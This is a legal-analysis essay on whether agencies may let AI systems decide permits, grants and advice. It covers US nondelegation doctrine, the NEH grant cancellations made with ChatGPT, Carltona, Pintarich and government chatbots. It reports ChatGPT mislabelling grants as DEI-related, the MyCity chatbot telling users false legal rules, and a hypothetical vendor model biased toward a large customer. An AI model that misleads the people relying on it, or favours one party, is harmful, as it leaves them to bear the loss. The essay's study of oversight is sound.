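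The Supreme Court has struck down provisions for lack of an intelligible principle only twice, both times in 1935. Both provisions were in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, the Act let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, but did not say when he should. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, the Act let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, but said very little about what fairness required. A New York poultry business had broken one of these codes, which covered wages, hours and how customers chose their chickens.

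Three justices wanted a stricter rule in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), a case about a statute that let the Attorney General decide how registration rules applied to sex offenders convicted before the statute passed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, would have required Congress to make the policy choices itself. Congress could then let the executive fill in details, find the facts that trigger a rule, or do work that already belongs to the executive. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept the older test by six votes to three. The statute in that case made telecoms carriers help pay for affordable service across the country and let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) work out how much. The majority thought Congress had given enough guidance by calling for "sufficient" funding, which it read as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

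The phrase "significantly harm wild fish" easily meets the current test. Because the doctrine concerns what Congress wrote, the result is the same whether a biologist or an AI agent applies those words. Under Gorsuch's test, the agent's exact task would matter more. A model that estimates how many young salmon a farm would infect with sea lice is finding a fact. If it also decides how many dead salmon count as "significant", that decision is closer to a policy choice, which Gorsuch's test might not let the biologists make either.

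### When the decision-maker is outside the government

A separate *private nondelegation doctrine* stops the government from giving unsupervised public power to private people or companies. The Congressional Research Service traces it to two cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), a statute let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with mine workers and applied the results to smaller producers too. The Supreme Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because businesses were regulating their own competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld an amended law under which boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

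*Consumers' Research* applied the same reasoning to the private nonprofit company that runs the telecoms fund. The company estimates the fund's expenses and submits projections of carriers' revenues, and the FCC uses these figures to set what carriers must pay. The FCC also appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections. The challengers objected that in practice the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court replied that it is enough if a private party's recommendations cannot take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

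That rule leaves agencies plenty of room to use a vendor's AI system. If a biologist must approve each of the system's recommendations before it takes effect, the arrangement appears to satisfy the rule, even if she approves 50 in an afternoon. The conflict of interest in *Carter Coal* could still arise through the vendor, for example if the model's developer has the largest fish-farming company as a customer and trains the model on that company's data. The biologist's power to reject recommendations would then protect smaller farms only if she could spot the bias.

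The law is less clear if the agent issues decisions itself and officials review only appeals. Federal appeals courts disagree about a similar arrangement in horse racing, where a statute lets a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, investigate and fine people, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can reverse a penalty afterwards. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Fifth Circuit found this unconstitutional, partly because penalties take effect at once unless someone grants a stay. The Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to the statute as a whole, since people can obtain review and the FTC could make rules requiring the Authority to ask permission first. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September 2026, including one from the federal government against the Fifth Circuit's decision.

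Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, a right of appeal would not make it lawful for a vendor to refuse permits by itself. But the Authority has its own statutory powers, whereas a vendor usually just supplies software that the agency uses. Courts may first have to decide whether the body exercising power is private, and they consider more than its official label. The Supreme Court has treated the rail company Amtrak as part of the government, partly because the political branches created it, control its board and define its mission.

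Under the same practical approach, a model looks like the agency's tool if the agency runs it on its own computers and agency staff choose the settings. A vendor has more influence if it hosts the model and can change it without notice. If an update by the vendor raised the share of refused permits from 10% to 25%, nobody at the agency would have chosen that result, and possibly nobody at the vendor would have either.

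*Consumers' Research* also rejected the Fifth Circuit's reason for striking down the telecoms scheme. The Fifth Circuit had relied on the combination of a broad statute and a private administrator, without deciding that either was enough alone. The Supreme Court refused to combine the two objections because the doctrines behind them guard against different things. A fish farmer therefore could not win by arguing that the vagueness of "significantly" and the size of the vendor's role are unconstitutional together, if neither is unconstitutional alone.

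### When the director lets someone else decide

An arrangement that the Constitution allows may still violate the agency's own statute. *Subdelegation*, the passing on of delegated power, raises much the same concern in public law that the old rule against a delegate delegating addresses in private law. The leading American case is *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies. Congress had told the FCC to decide which parts of the established telephone companies' networks must be leased to competitors. The FCC let state regulators make some of those decisions because conditions varied from place to place.

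The court held that it could not. Judges presume that Congress lets officials delegate decisions to their subordinates, unless there is evidence otherwise. But an agency needs positive evidence of Congress's permission to delegate decisions to outsiders, even state governments. The court's main concern was accountability, because an outside body may have different goals from the agency's and the public may not know whom to blame for what it does. Outsiders may still gather facts and give advice, and an agency may sometimes make its own approval conditional on an outsider's.

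If a court regarded the AI agent as a subordinate, the presumption would favour the director. But the agent seems a poor fit for that category, because she can discipline a biologist or ask him to justify a refusal in court, and she can do neither with an AI agent. Some statutes also name the people who may receive a power. The FCC's statute, for example, provides for delegation to the agency's employees, a category that doesn't include software.

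The Constitution's Appointments Clause is another obstacle because it controls who may choose the people who exercise significant federal authority in continuing positions. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the clause to the Securities and Exchange Commission's administrative law judges. If the Commission gave one of these judges' jobs to an AI agent and called the agent a subordinate, there would be no person to appoint.

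Most agencies would probably defend their use of AI by arguing that the agent is a tool, and that the director delegates nothing to it, just as she delegates nothing to a thermometer. But a thermometer leaves the decision to whoever reads it. If the agent refuses permits and no official reviews the refusals, the director has to argue that she made those decisions in advance, when she chose the agent and wrote its instructions. That is plausible for a fixed rule, such as refusing every farm within a mile of a salmon river. It is much less plausible for a standard like "significant harm", where the agent supplies most of the judgment. British and Australian law have handled this difficulty in different ways.

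If the agent is really a vendor's service, the presumption against outsiders applies, and the agency would be safest using it to gather facts or give advice. The D.C. Circuit warned, though, that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decisions and call them advice. That warning is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's phrase "regardless of how freely given". Part of the explanation is that the Supreme Court was deciding what the Constitution permits, and Congress can demand more of an agency than the Constitution does. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the FCC itself brought in the private company, much as it had brought in the state regulators. Until a court has applied the Supreme Court's looser phrase to an ordinary question of subdelegation, an agency would be unwise to rely on it.

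A court may never find out how closely an official reviewed a recommendation. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over charges at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, though assistants may sift and summarise it. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that the Secretary of Agriculture should not have had to testify about how he had studied the record. Judges make exceptions when there is strong evidence of bad faith. Without it, a court is unlikely to make the biologist who approves 50 recommendations in an afternoon explain how she reviewed them.

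### The case for machine learning, and the replies

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr applied these doctrines to agencies that use machine learning to decide individual cases or make rules. They concluded that existing law allows agencies to do both, as long as people choose the goals and supervise the results.

Someone must give an AI system an *objective function*, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise, such as the number of wrong forecasts. Coglianese and Lehr reasoned that a goal stated this exactly is at least as intelligible as the broad phrases that courts have accepted as intelligible principles. They also argued that courts distrust private delegates largely because of their self-interest, which an algorithm lacks. They compared algorithms to the measuring instruments on which agencies have long relied.

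An exact objective function helps only if it carries out what the statute says. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot fix a statute that lacks an intelligible principle by adopting a precise standard of its own, because the principle has to come from Congress.

The argument also suits the forecasting systems of 2017 better than it suits language models. A developer trains a language model for general purposes, and the fisheries agency then instructs it in words. An instruction to refuse farms that would "significantly harm wild fish" is as vague as the statute. The agency could write a more detailed instruction, but a language model does not require that detail, whereas Coglianese and Lehr expected the mathematics to require it.

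Critics have focused on the opacity of AI systems. A federal court can set aside an agency's decision if the agency failed to examine the relevant data or explain the decision satisfactorily. Coglianese and Lehr thought an agency could meet this requirement by explaining the system's goal, its data and how well it performed in tests, without tracing every calculation. That should often be enough to defend the choice of a system, but it is less useful to a fish farmer who has lost a permit and wants to know what was wrong with his farm. If the agency tells him that the model was right about 94% of past applications, he still cannot tell whether it was wrong about his.

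In 2017 a federal court in Texas allowed Houston's teachers to pursue a claim on similar grounds. Their school district had judged their performance using scores from the software of a private company that kept its methods secret. The judge thought the district might have denied the teachers due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution requires, because they had no way to verify their scores.

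A language model can at least write a page of reasons for each refusal, though those reasons may not be what produced it. A biologist who has read the application can check the reasons against it and correct them before she signs. If nobody has read the application, no official has judged the agency's explanation to be correct.

Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron make a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Courts and Congress have tolerated broad delegations because agencies have expertise and can use it flexibly, so an agency weakens the case for its delegated power when it relies on systems that its staff cannot explain or adjust. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger add in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies buying such systems often adopt the policy choices built into them, such as how to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger, and treat those choices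 as technical details of a purchase.

These objections do not show that using AI is an unlawful delegation. Expertise is a reason for Congress to delegate, but no court makes an agency prove its expertise again each time it buys software. The objections are relevant to which uses of AI a court should accept. Twelve biologists who use a model to find the 200 riskiest farms, and then study those farms properly, are probably applying more expertise than they could by skimming all 2,000 applications. That reasoning would not apply if the agency dismissed the biologists and relied on the model alone.

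### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) supports research, museums and public programmes. Congress gave the power to make NEH grants to a chairperson, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The chairperson must normally wait for an expert council's recommendation before approving or refusing an application. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million.

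On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon held the grant cancellations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (NEH). Much of her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* is about who made the decisions. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who had no experience of humanities grants, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created by executive order. NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the president had told agencies to stop funding, but Fox wanted to find more grants connected with those subjects.

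Fox pasted short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI". He required each answer to begin with "Yes" or "No" and fit within 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a whaling museum's plan for an "inclusive" exhibition, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that he and Cavanaugh used to choose which grants to cancel, and neither of them read the applications.

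Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald allowed his name to be used on the cancellation letters, but DOGE staff typed the signature and Fox sent the letters from an account outside the NEH.

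McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions without the authority to do so. Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants, and an executive order cannot create authority that Congress has withheld. And the orders the government relied on gave DOGE only an advisory role, as the government had told the Supreme Court in another case. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but the judge found that the documents contradicted him. McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

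McMahon also found that the government had violated the Constitution in two ways, by cancelling grants for the viewpoints it saw in them and by using race, religion, sex and other traits to choose which grants to cancel. On these claims, the government tried to put some of the blame on ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that officials who adopt an AI system's classifications make them the government's own. The government could not identify any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and spared the grant.

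The ruling does not hold that using AI is an unlawful delegation. Fox and Cavanaugh would have lacked authority even if they had sorted the grants by hand. If McDonald had put the same questions to ChatGPT and chosen the grants himself, the objection that the wrong people decided would not have applied. A court would still have had to decide whether the statute lets a chairperson cancel grants in bulk for reasons Congress never adopted, and the constitutional violations would have remained.

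McMahon also did not decide whether ChatGPT's one-line rationales adequately explained the cancellations. The grantees had argued that the cancellations were arbitrary, but recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear that claim, and the grantees had already won on other grounds. McDonald's testimony suggests that the claim might have succeeded, because when he was shown some of the rationales under oath, he agreed that they identified no connection with DEI.

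The judge declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the letters, but did not order it to pay the grants. An appeal by the government goes to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The grantees' appeal to that court is separate. The American Council of Learned Societies filed it in August 2025, after McMahon had dismissed part of the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

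### Did the acting chairman give his "say-so"?

The ruling seems at first hard to reconcile with *Consumers' Research*. McDonald let the letters go out in his name, and if an agency's approval counts "regardless of how freely given", the government could argue that his approval was enough. McMahon cited neither *Consumers' Research* nor *US Telecom* when she discussed DOGE's authority, so she did not answer this argument directly.

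The most likely answer is that McDonald had no real power to refuse. The FCC may accept every figure the private company sends it, but it can change any of them and sets the final charge itself. McDonald tried to save some grants and failed. On this reading, officials may approve recommendations as readily as they like, as long as a refusal would stop the decision from taking effect.

The two cases also involved different kinds of outsider. DOGE was part of the government, so the private nondelegation doctrine did not apply to it. *US Telecom* is closer, because the FCC had likewise let another public body make decisions that Congress had assigned to the FCC. If a court treated DOGE as an outsider to the NEH, it would look for evidence that Congress had allowed the NEH to hand over its decisions, and McMahon found no statute that gave DOGE that power. But a court might be more lenient when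 one federal body helps another than the D.C. Circuit was with state regulators.

For the fish farms, the director should therefore make sure her staff can stop the agent. If a biologist can block a decision by refusing it, her approval is probably valid, even if she almost never refuses. If the agent sends the letter after 24 hours whether or not she has responded, it is much harder to say that she approved anything. Her habit of agreeing would still matter if the agent turned out to discriminate. The agency could not blame the software, because the biologist would have made its answers the agency's own by adopting them.

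Someone who challenges such a decision also needs evidence of how officials made it. In July 2025, before the government had disclosed how it chose the grants, McMahon thought the claim that DOGE lacked authority was unlikely to succeed. The government had at first produced 27 documents as its complete record, and none mentioned AI. After she ordered it to search again, it handed over about 3,700 more, and the grantees' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. A fish farmer who suspected nobody had read his application would face the same difficulty, since the letter refusing his permit would carry the director's name either way.

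## When does software's output count as a government's own decision or promise?

A fish farmer may receive a refusal in the director's name even though the director never saw his case. In a large department, officials decide most cases on a superior's behalf, and British courts treat those decisions as the superior's own. It is unsettled whether a program can also decide in someone else's name, or whether a promise made by a government's chatbot can count as the government's promise.

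### The minister's alter ego

The British rule comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Wartime regulations let the Commissioners take over land and buildings, and a senior official wrote to Carltona, a food manufacturer, to take over its factory. The company objected that the responsible minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal reasoned that no minister could attend personally to everything a modern department does, so officials exercise his powers for him, and constitutionally their decisions are his. If he leaves important work to someone too junior, he must answer for that in Parliament.

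An official acting under *Carltona* uses the minister's own power as the minister's "alter ego", and the minister remains legally responsible, whereas a delegate receives a power and takes on legal responsibility for using it. Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, calls the *Carltona* arrangement *devolution* to distinguish it from delegation. The rule against subdelegation does not apply because the minister has not handed his power to anyone else.

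### Can a minister act through software?

Suppose a British minister has the power to license fish farms, and her department wants an AI agent to grant and refuse the licences. She would be responsible for the agent's decisions, as she is for her officials'. But *Carltona* also assumes a chain of command. The minister can ask an official why he refused a licence and discipline him if he was careless, and Parliament can question the minister about both.

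Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned government lawyers in the 2025 lecture *AI and Public Law* not to assume that *Carltona* extends to automated systems. A statutory power to delegate to a person may not cover software either, because legislators have seldom had automation in mind. A public body should therefore first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. Sales sees little difficulty if an official actively decides with AI's help. But if the system decides individual cases and people supervise it only in general terms, a court might doubt that its output is a "decision" of the kind the statute requires.

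Sales's lecture does not bind any court, and it left the question open. Casale would answer it by treating automation as devolution. Software cannot take on legal responsibility, so a minister cannot delegate to it in the strict sense, but she can devolve work to it and remain responsible. This argument is attractive for citizens because *Carltona* has limits that a judge can apply without understanding how a model reached its answer.

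One limit is how serious the decision is. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court quashed the convictions of the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order detaining him, and the court held that Parliament had meant the Secretary of State to make such a serious decision personally. Casale reasons that courts could likewise let software decide minor matters but not, for example, how likely an offender is to commit another crime.

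Courts have also considered seniority. In *Oladehinde* (1991), the House of Lords allowed two immigration inspectors, with 22 and 24 years' experience, to issue notices of intention to deport. Casale suggests that consistent output might substitute for experience when the decision-maker is a program. That seems inadequate, because a program can be consistently wrong. A department would do better to test how often the AI agent's decisions on past applications matched those of experienced biologists, and which decisions were right when they differed.

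The last limit is about oversight. In *Bourgass* (2015), prison rules forbade staff to segregate a prisoner for more than 72 hours without the Secretary of State's authority. The Supreme Court held that the prison's own managers could not give that authority in his name, because the rule was meant to ensure that someone outside the prison checked what they were doing. Casale thinks a system bought from a private vendor needs similar scrutiny, since the link between the vendor's software and the minister may be weak.

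Casale also replies to Coglianese and Lehr, who compared algorithms to measuring instruments. She argues that a machine-learning system keeps changing its internal settings as it learns, so officials do not control how it reaches its results. But a department can run a language model whose settings stay fixed. Its officials still could not trace how the model weighed the evidence on a particular farm.

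Her approach is useful if a court accepts software as a minister's alter ego. But the chain of command is a large part of the reason for *Carltona*, and software is not part of that chain. For decisions as important to people as licensing, it seems better to follow Sales and require clear authority from Parliament.

Even a minister with that authority must not *fetter her discretion*, which means applying a policy so rigidly that she stops considering individual cases. Jennifer Cobbe analysed this problem in a 2019 article on judicial review of automated decisions, which both Sales and Casale cite. A machine-learning system typically applies one statistical model to everybody, so courts may find it unsuitable where officials must weigh personal circumstances or allow exceptions. The objection is weaker against a language model, which can respond to a farmer's letter about the unusual currents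 at his site. But if the department has instructed the model to refuse every farm within a mile of a salmon river, the letter will make no difference.

Sales suggests that a department could lawfully rely on AI if an official considers all the relevant data, exercises meaningful oversight, and has the competence and authority to change the result. Casale is stricter, and contrasts two cases about relying on other people's judgments. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister had a policy of refusing planning permission whenever the agriculture minister objected, and the court held that he had let his colleague decide. In a 2005 case, the Audit Commission was allowed to adopt another inspectorate's scores for local councils, mainly because the scoring was transparent and objective. Casale concludes that an official who uses an opaque model must in effect make her own decision alongside it,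 which would remove much of the reason for using the model.

### A letter that no one meant to write

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed the request with Pintarich and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it before Celantano had read it.

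In the letter, dated 8 December 2014, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had no power to decide again, because the letter had already settled the matter.

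All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But two of them held that the office had made no decision to cancel the interest. They reasoned that such a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while he considered the rest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so large a sum.

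The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often. They also refused to let Pintarich argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office was estopped from going back on it, because he had not raised those arguments at trial.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. He reasoned that people could ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, but Celantano was authorized to cancel the interest and responsible for dealing with the request. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, the office could not have disowned it, and Kerr thought a letter produced from a template was no different. He also doubted that such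 cases would stay rare, because the idea that a decision involves human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

Kerr had the better argument about precedent, because the majority took their test from a case about when a refugee tribunal's decision became final. Nobody in that case doubted that a person had made the decision. But the majority's ruling stands, since in October 2018 the High Court refused to hear an appeal. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018) found the legal reasoning engaging but "practically of no help in the administration of a modern taxation system".

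Celantano meant to send a letter, but if an AI agent refuses a fish-farm licence and no official considers the application, nobody has gone through a mental process. On the majority's test there may then be no decision at all, and the farmer might have nothing to challenge. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) warns that this could give agencies a perverse incentive to automate in order to avoid judicial review. The test can hurt agencies too, because a refusal that is not a decision leaves the application open. Farmers who built their cages in reliance on a licence from the agent are at greatest risk. According to Casale, British law does not require a mental process in this way, and courts there have usually reviewed the final outcome.

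### Statutes that name a decision-maker

The Australian Parliament can avoid the problem by passing a statute that treats a computer's decision as an official's. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. By 2024, federal law contained 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee by Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026).

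The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, says in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that an automated system may make a decision under a statute only with express legislative authority. The provision granting that authority must also give someone ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or the head of the agency. It typically does so by stating that the system's decision "is taken to be made by" that person. A fish farmer would then have a decision to challenge and an official to answer for it, even if that official knew nothing about his case.

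This works much like the commercial statutes that attribute a program's orders to its user. The fiction is convenient when a decision depends on a plain fact, such as whether someone's name is on a register, but strained when the system has to exercise judgment. OPC therefore tells agencies to get legal advice before they ask for a provision covering discretionary decisions, and warns that Senate committees will look closely at it.

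A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with disabilities, went further. As introduced, it would let the scheme's chief executive use computer programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgments and form a required "state of mind". Brennan and colleagues believed that no Australian statute had expressly allowed this before. They recommended that people generally make such decisions, except where automation clearly benefits the person concerned. The Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) records that the resulting Act was in force by 20 August.

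Brennan and colleagues also point to a tool for setting older Australians' care packages. Human assessors had to accept its results. By March 2026 people had filed 834 requests for review. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Senate had passed a bill to make the tool support the assessors' judgment instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not yet passed it.

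Pressure for a general law comes from Robodebt, an automated scheme that claimed people had been overpaid welfare, based on the false assumption that they earned their income evenly over time. The government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people, according to Sales's (2025) lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*. A royal commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* records more than 40 submissions to a consultation on the idea, but the government was still consulting in September 2026. By then, Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, had introduced her own bill. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*,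 though the government seemed unlikely to support it.

From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that the requirement can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

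### Data-protection limits in Europe and Britain

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023), holding that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. An output can therefore count as a decision under this law before any person has considered it, which is almost the reverse of the result in *Pintarich*.

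Britain loosened its version in 2025. As Sales explains, the general prohibition now covers only especially sensitive data, such as medical records. For other personal data, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it tells the person about it and lets them comment, contest the result and have a human intervene. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so it still counts as solely automated if an official clicks "approve" without reading anything.

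These laws protect only individuals, so a company applying for a fish-farm licence cannot rely on them. They also do not settle whether the minister's own statute lets her use software to decide.

### When the government's agent gets the law wrong

Pintarich lost although Celantano had the power to cancel the interest. People who rely on an official who lacks the necessary power have a weaker case, especially in the United States, where apparent authority generally does not bind the federal government.

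In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), two brothers in Idaho wanted to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with a government-owned insurer. They told its local agents that they had reseeded 400 of those acres after winter wheat failed there. The agents assured them that the whole crop was insurable, and the insurer accepted their application, which did not mention the reseeding. After a drought destroyed most of the wheat, the insurer refused to pay because its published regulations excluded reseeded crops.

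The Supreme Court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but ruled five to four for the corporation. It held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent is exceeding his authority, even if the agent does not know it. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to study the regulations the government publishes each day. He accepted that citizens should "turn square corners" when dealing with the government, but saw no reason why the government should not do the same.

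In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder with a disability pension asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office described a rule that Congress had already changed and gave him an outdated form. He took extra work as a school bus driver, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court refused to restore them. Under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law, so an official's mistake cannot authorise a payment that a statute forbids.

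The Court left open the possibility of estoppel against the government, though it noted that it had reversed every such finding it had reviewed. People also have some protection against punishment for relying on what officials tell them. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after the commission told them they had a right to do so.

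British law gives more protection to promises that an authority had the power to make. A *legitimate expectation* arises when a public body makes a clear promise without relevant qualifications, or has a settled practice on which people can rely. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority promised a severely disabled woman and other patients that they could live in a particular home for life, then decided to close the building. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because breaking it would have been so unfair as to be an abuse of power.

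The protection has limits. Sales notes that a government may depart from a promise in good faith for genuine policy reasons, though fairness may require it to hear from the people affected first. An expectation also cannot normally give an authority powers that Parliament has withheld. The wheat farmers might therefore have lost in Britain too, but Pintarich would have had a much better case, since the tax office could lawfully have accepted the sum in its letter.

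### Advice from an official chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website in October 2023 to answer questions from businesses. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had wrongly told users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. The city kept it online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down.

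A restaurant owner who followed the advice about tips could not expect the city's error to excuse him. The chatbot had no power to change the law, and New York courts rarely hold a city to its officials' mistakes. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city had given a developer a permit for a 31-storey building where zoning allowed only 19. New York's highest court let the city revoke the permit for the excess floors, although the developer had already built them. A court might spare the owner a fine, but his waiters could still claim their tips, because the city cannot waive a right that the law gives them.

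Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied such tools in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), mainly through the Interactive Tax Assistant of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The assistant asks taxpayers a series of questions, then tells them, for example, whether they can deduct an expense. Blank and Osofsky use the word *simplexity* for guidance that makes complicated law look simple without changing it. The assistant's answer may be clear and personal even when the law is uncertain, and it can be wrong in the taxpayer's favour or against her.

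A taxpayer who follows a mistaken answer from the tool still owes the tax and may also owe a penalty. A statute requires the IRS to cancel penalties caused by its own wrong written advice, but only if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and gave accurate information. The IRS does not treat the tool's answers as such advice. Blank and Osofsky point out that this is hardest on people who cannot afford an adviser. A wealthier taxpayer can pay a professional who knows where the simple answer is wrong, and can often avoid a penalty by showing that she relied on that professional's advice.

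The tools they studied mostly gave answers people had written in advance, so an agency could check each one. A language model composes a new answer to each question, so the agency cannot check them all. In Britain, someone who relied on such an answer would also struggle to show a legitimate expectation, because general information about a licence is not clearly a promise, and a warning that the chatbot may be wrong could count as a relevant qualification.

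### Should the citizen bear the loss?

A business may therefore have to honour its chatbot's mistake, or pay compensation as Air Canada did, while a citizen who relies on a government chatbot's mistake may bear the loss herself. The main argument for this difference is democratic, because an official who overpromises spends public money and may override a rule that the legislature chose, whereas a company spends its own money. Chatbots increase the danger because one error can reach thousands of people. If every answer bound the tax office, a software fault could in effect change the tax code until someone noticed the fault.

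The Supreme Court added practical reasons in *Richmond*. Citizens might invent conversations with officials or collude with them. Agencies that had to pay for wrong advice might also give less advice, which would hurt the many people they advise correctly.

The worry that people will invent conversations is much weaker for a chatbot, since the agency can keep a record of every answer. The worry that agencies will give less advice is more serious, but an agency that never pays for errors also has less reason to test its chatbot before launching it. The agency can spread the cost of a mistake across all taxpayers, whereas the welder had to bear it alone. A government also has little reason to blame people for not reading the regulations if it offers a chatbot so that they don't have to.

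These criticisms support relief from penalties more strongly than they support making every answer binding. If the IRS cancelled the penalty but still collected the tax, the taxpayer would pay only what anyone else in the same position would owe. Cancelling a penalty would not help the welder. He did not turn down income or break a rule on purpose, but he lost benefits he would have kept with correct advice. He would need compensation, and after *Richmond* only Congress can provide it.

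Legislatures can also protect people who rely on official advice, though someone else may bear the cost. In 1947, the year *Merrill* was decided, Congress gave employers a defence to certain wage claims if they had relied in good faith on a written ruling from the federal official in charge of wage law. A similar defence for users of the MyCity chatbot would have protected the restaurant owner but left his waiters to bear the loss, unless the city had to repay them.

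## How do rules of engagement delegate force, and can a machine act under them?

After a city's chatbot gives bad advice, a court or legislature can decide who bears the loss, but no later decision can help someone killed in a mistaken air strike. Armed forces therefore use rules of engagement to try to settle in advance what force each level of command may use and when it must ask for authority to use more.

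### Who writes the rules

American forces start from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Secretary of Defense approves and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues. Commanders adapt these rules to a particular mission, region or threat. The text dates from 2005, and *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still describes it as the main reference. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy with the classified passages blacked out.

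Countries generally classify their rules of engagement for real operations, so officers from different countries find it hard to discuss them. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers an unclassified menu of model rules that any country can use. The rules are numbered, and many have blanks to fill in. Rule 57 D, for example, permits force, including deadly force, against specified units that enter a specified area without permission.

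Law, policy and the mission all affect which rules a commander gets. The law of armed conflict sets the outer limit. For instance, it forbids an attack if the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A government may adopt a stricter policy and forbid any attack in which it foresees civilian harm.

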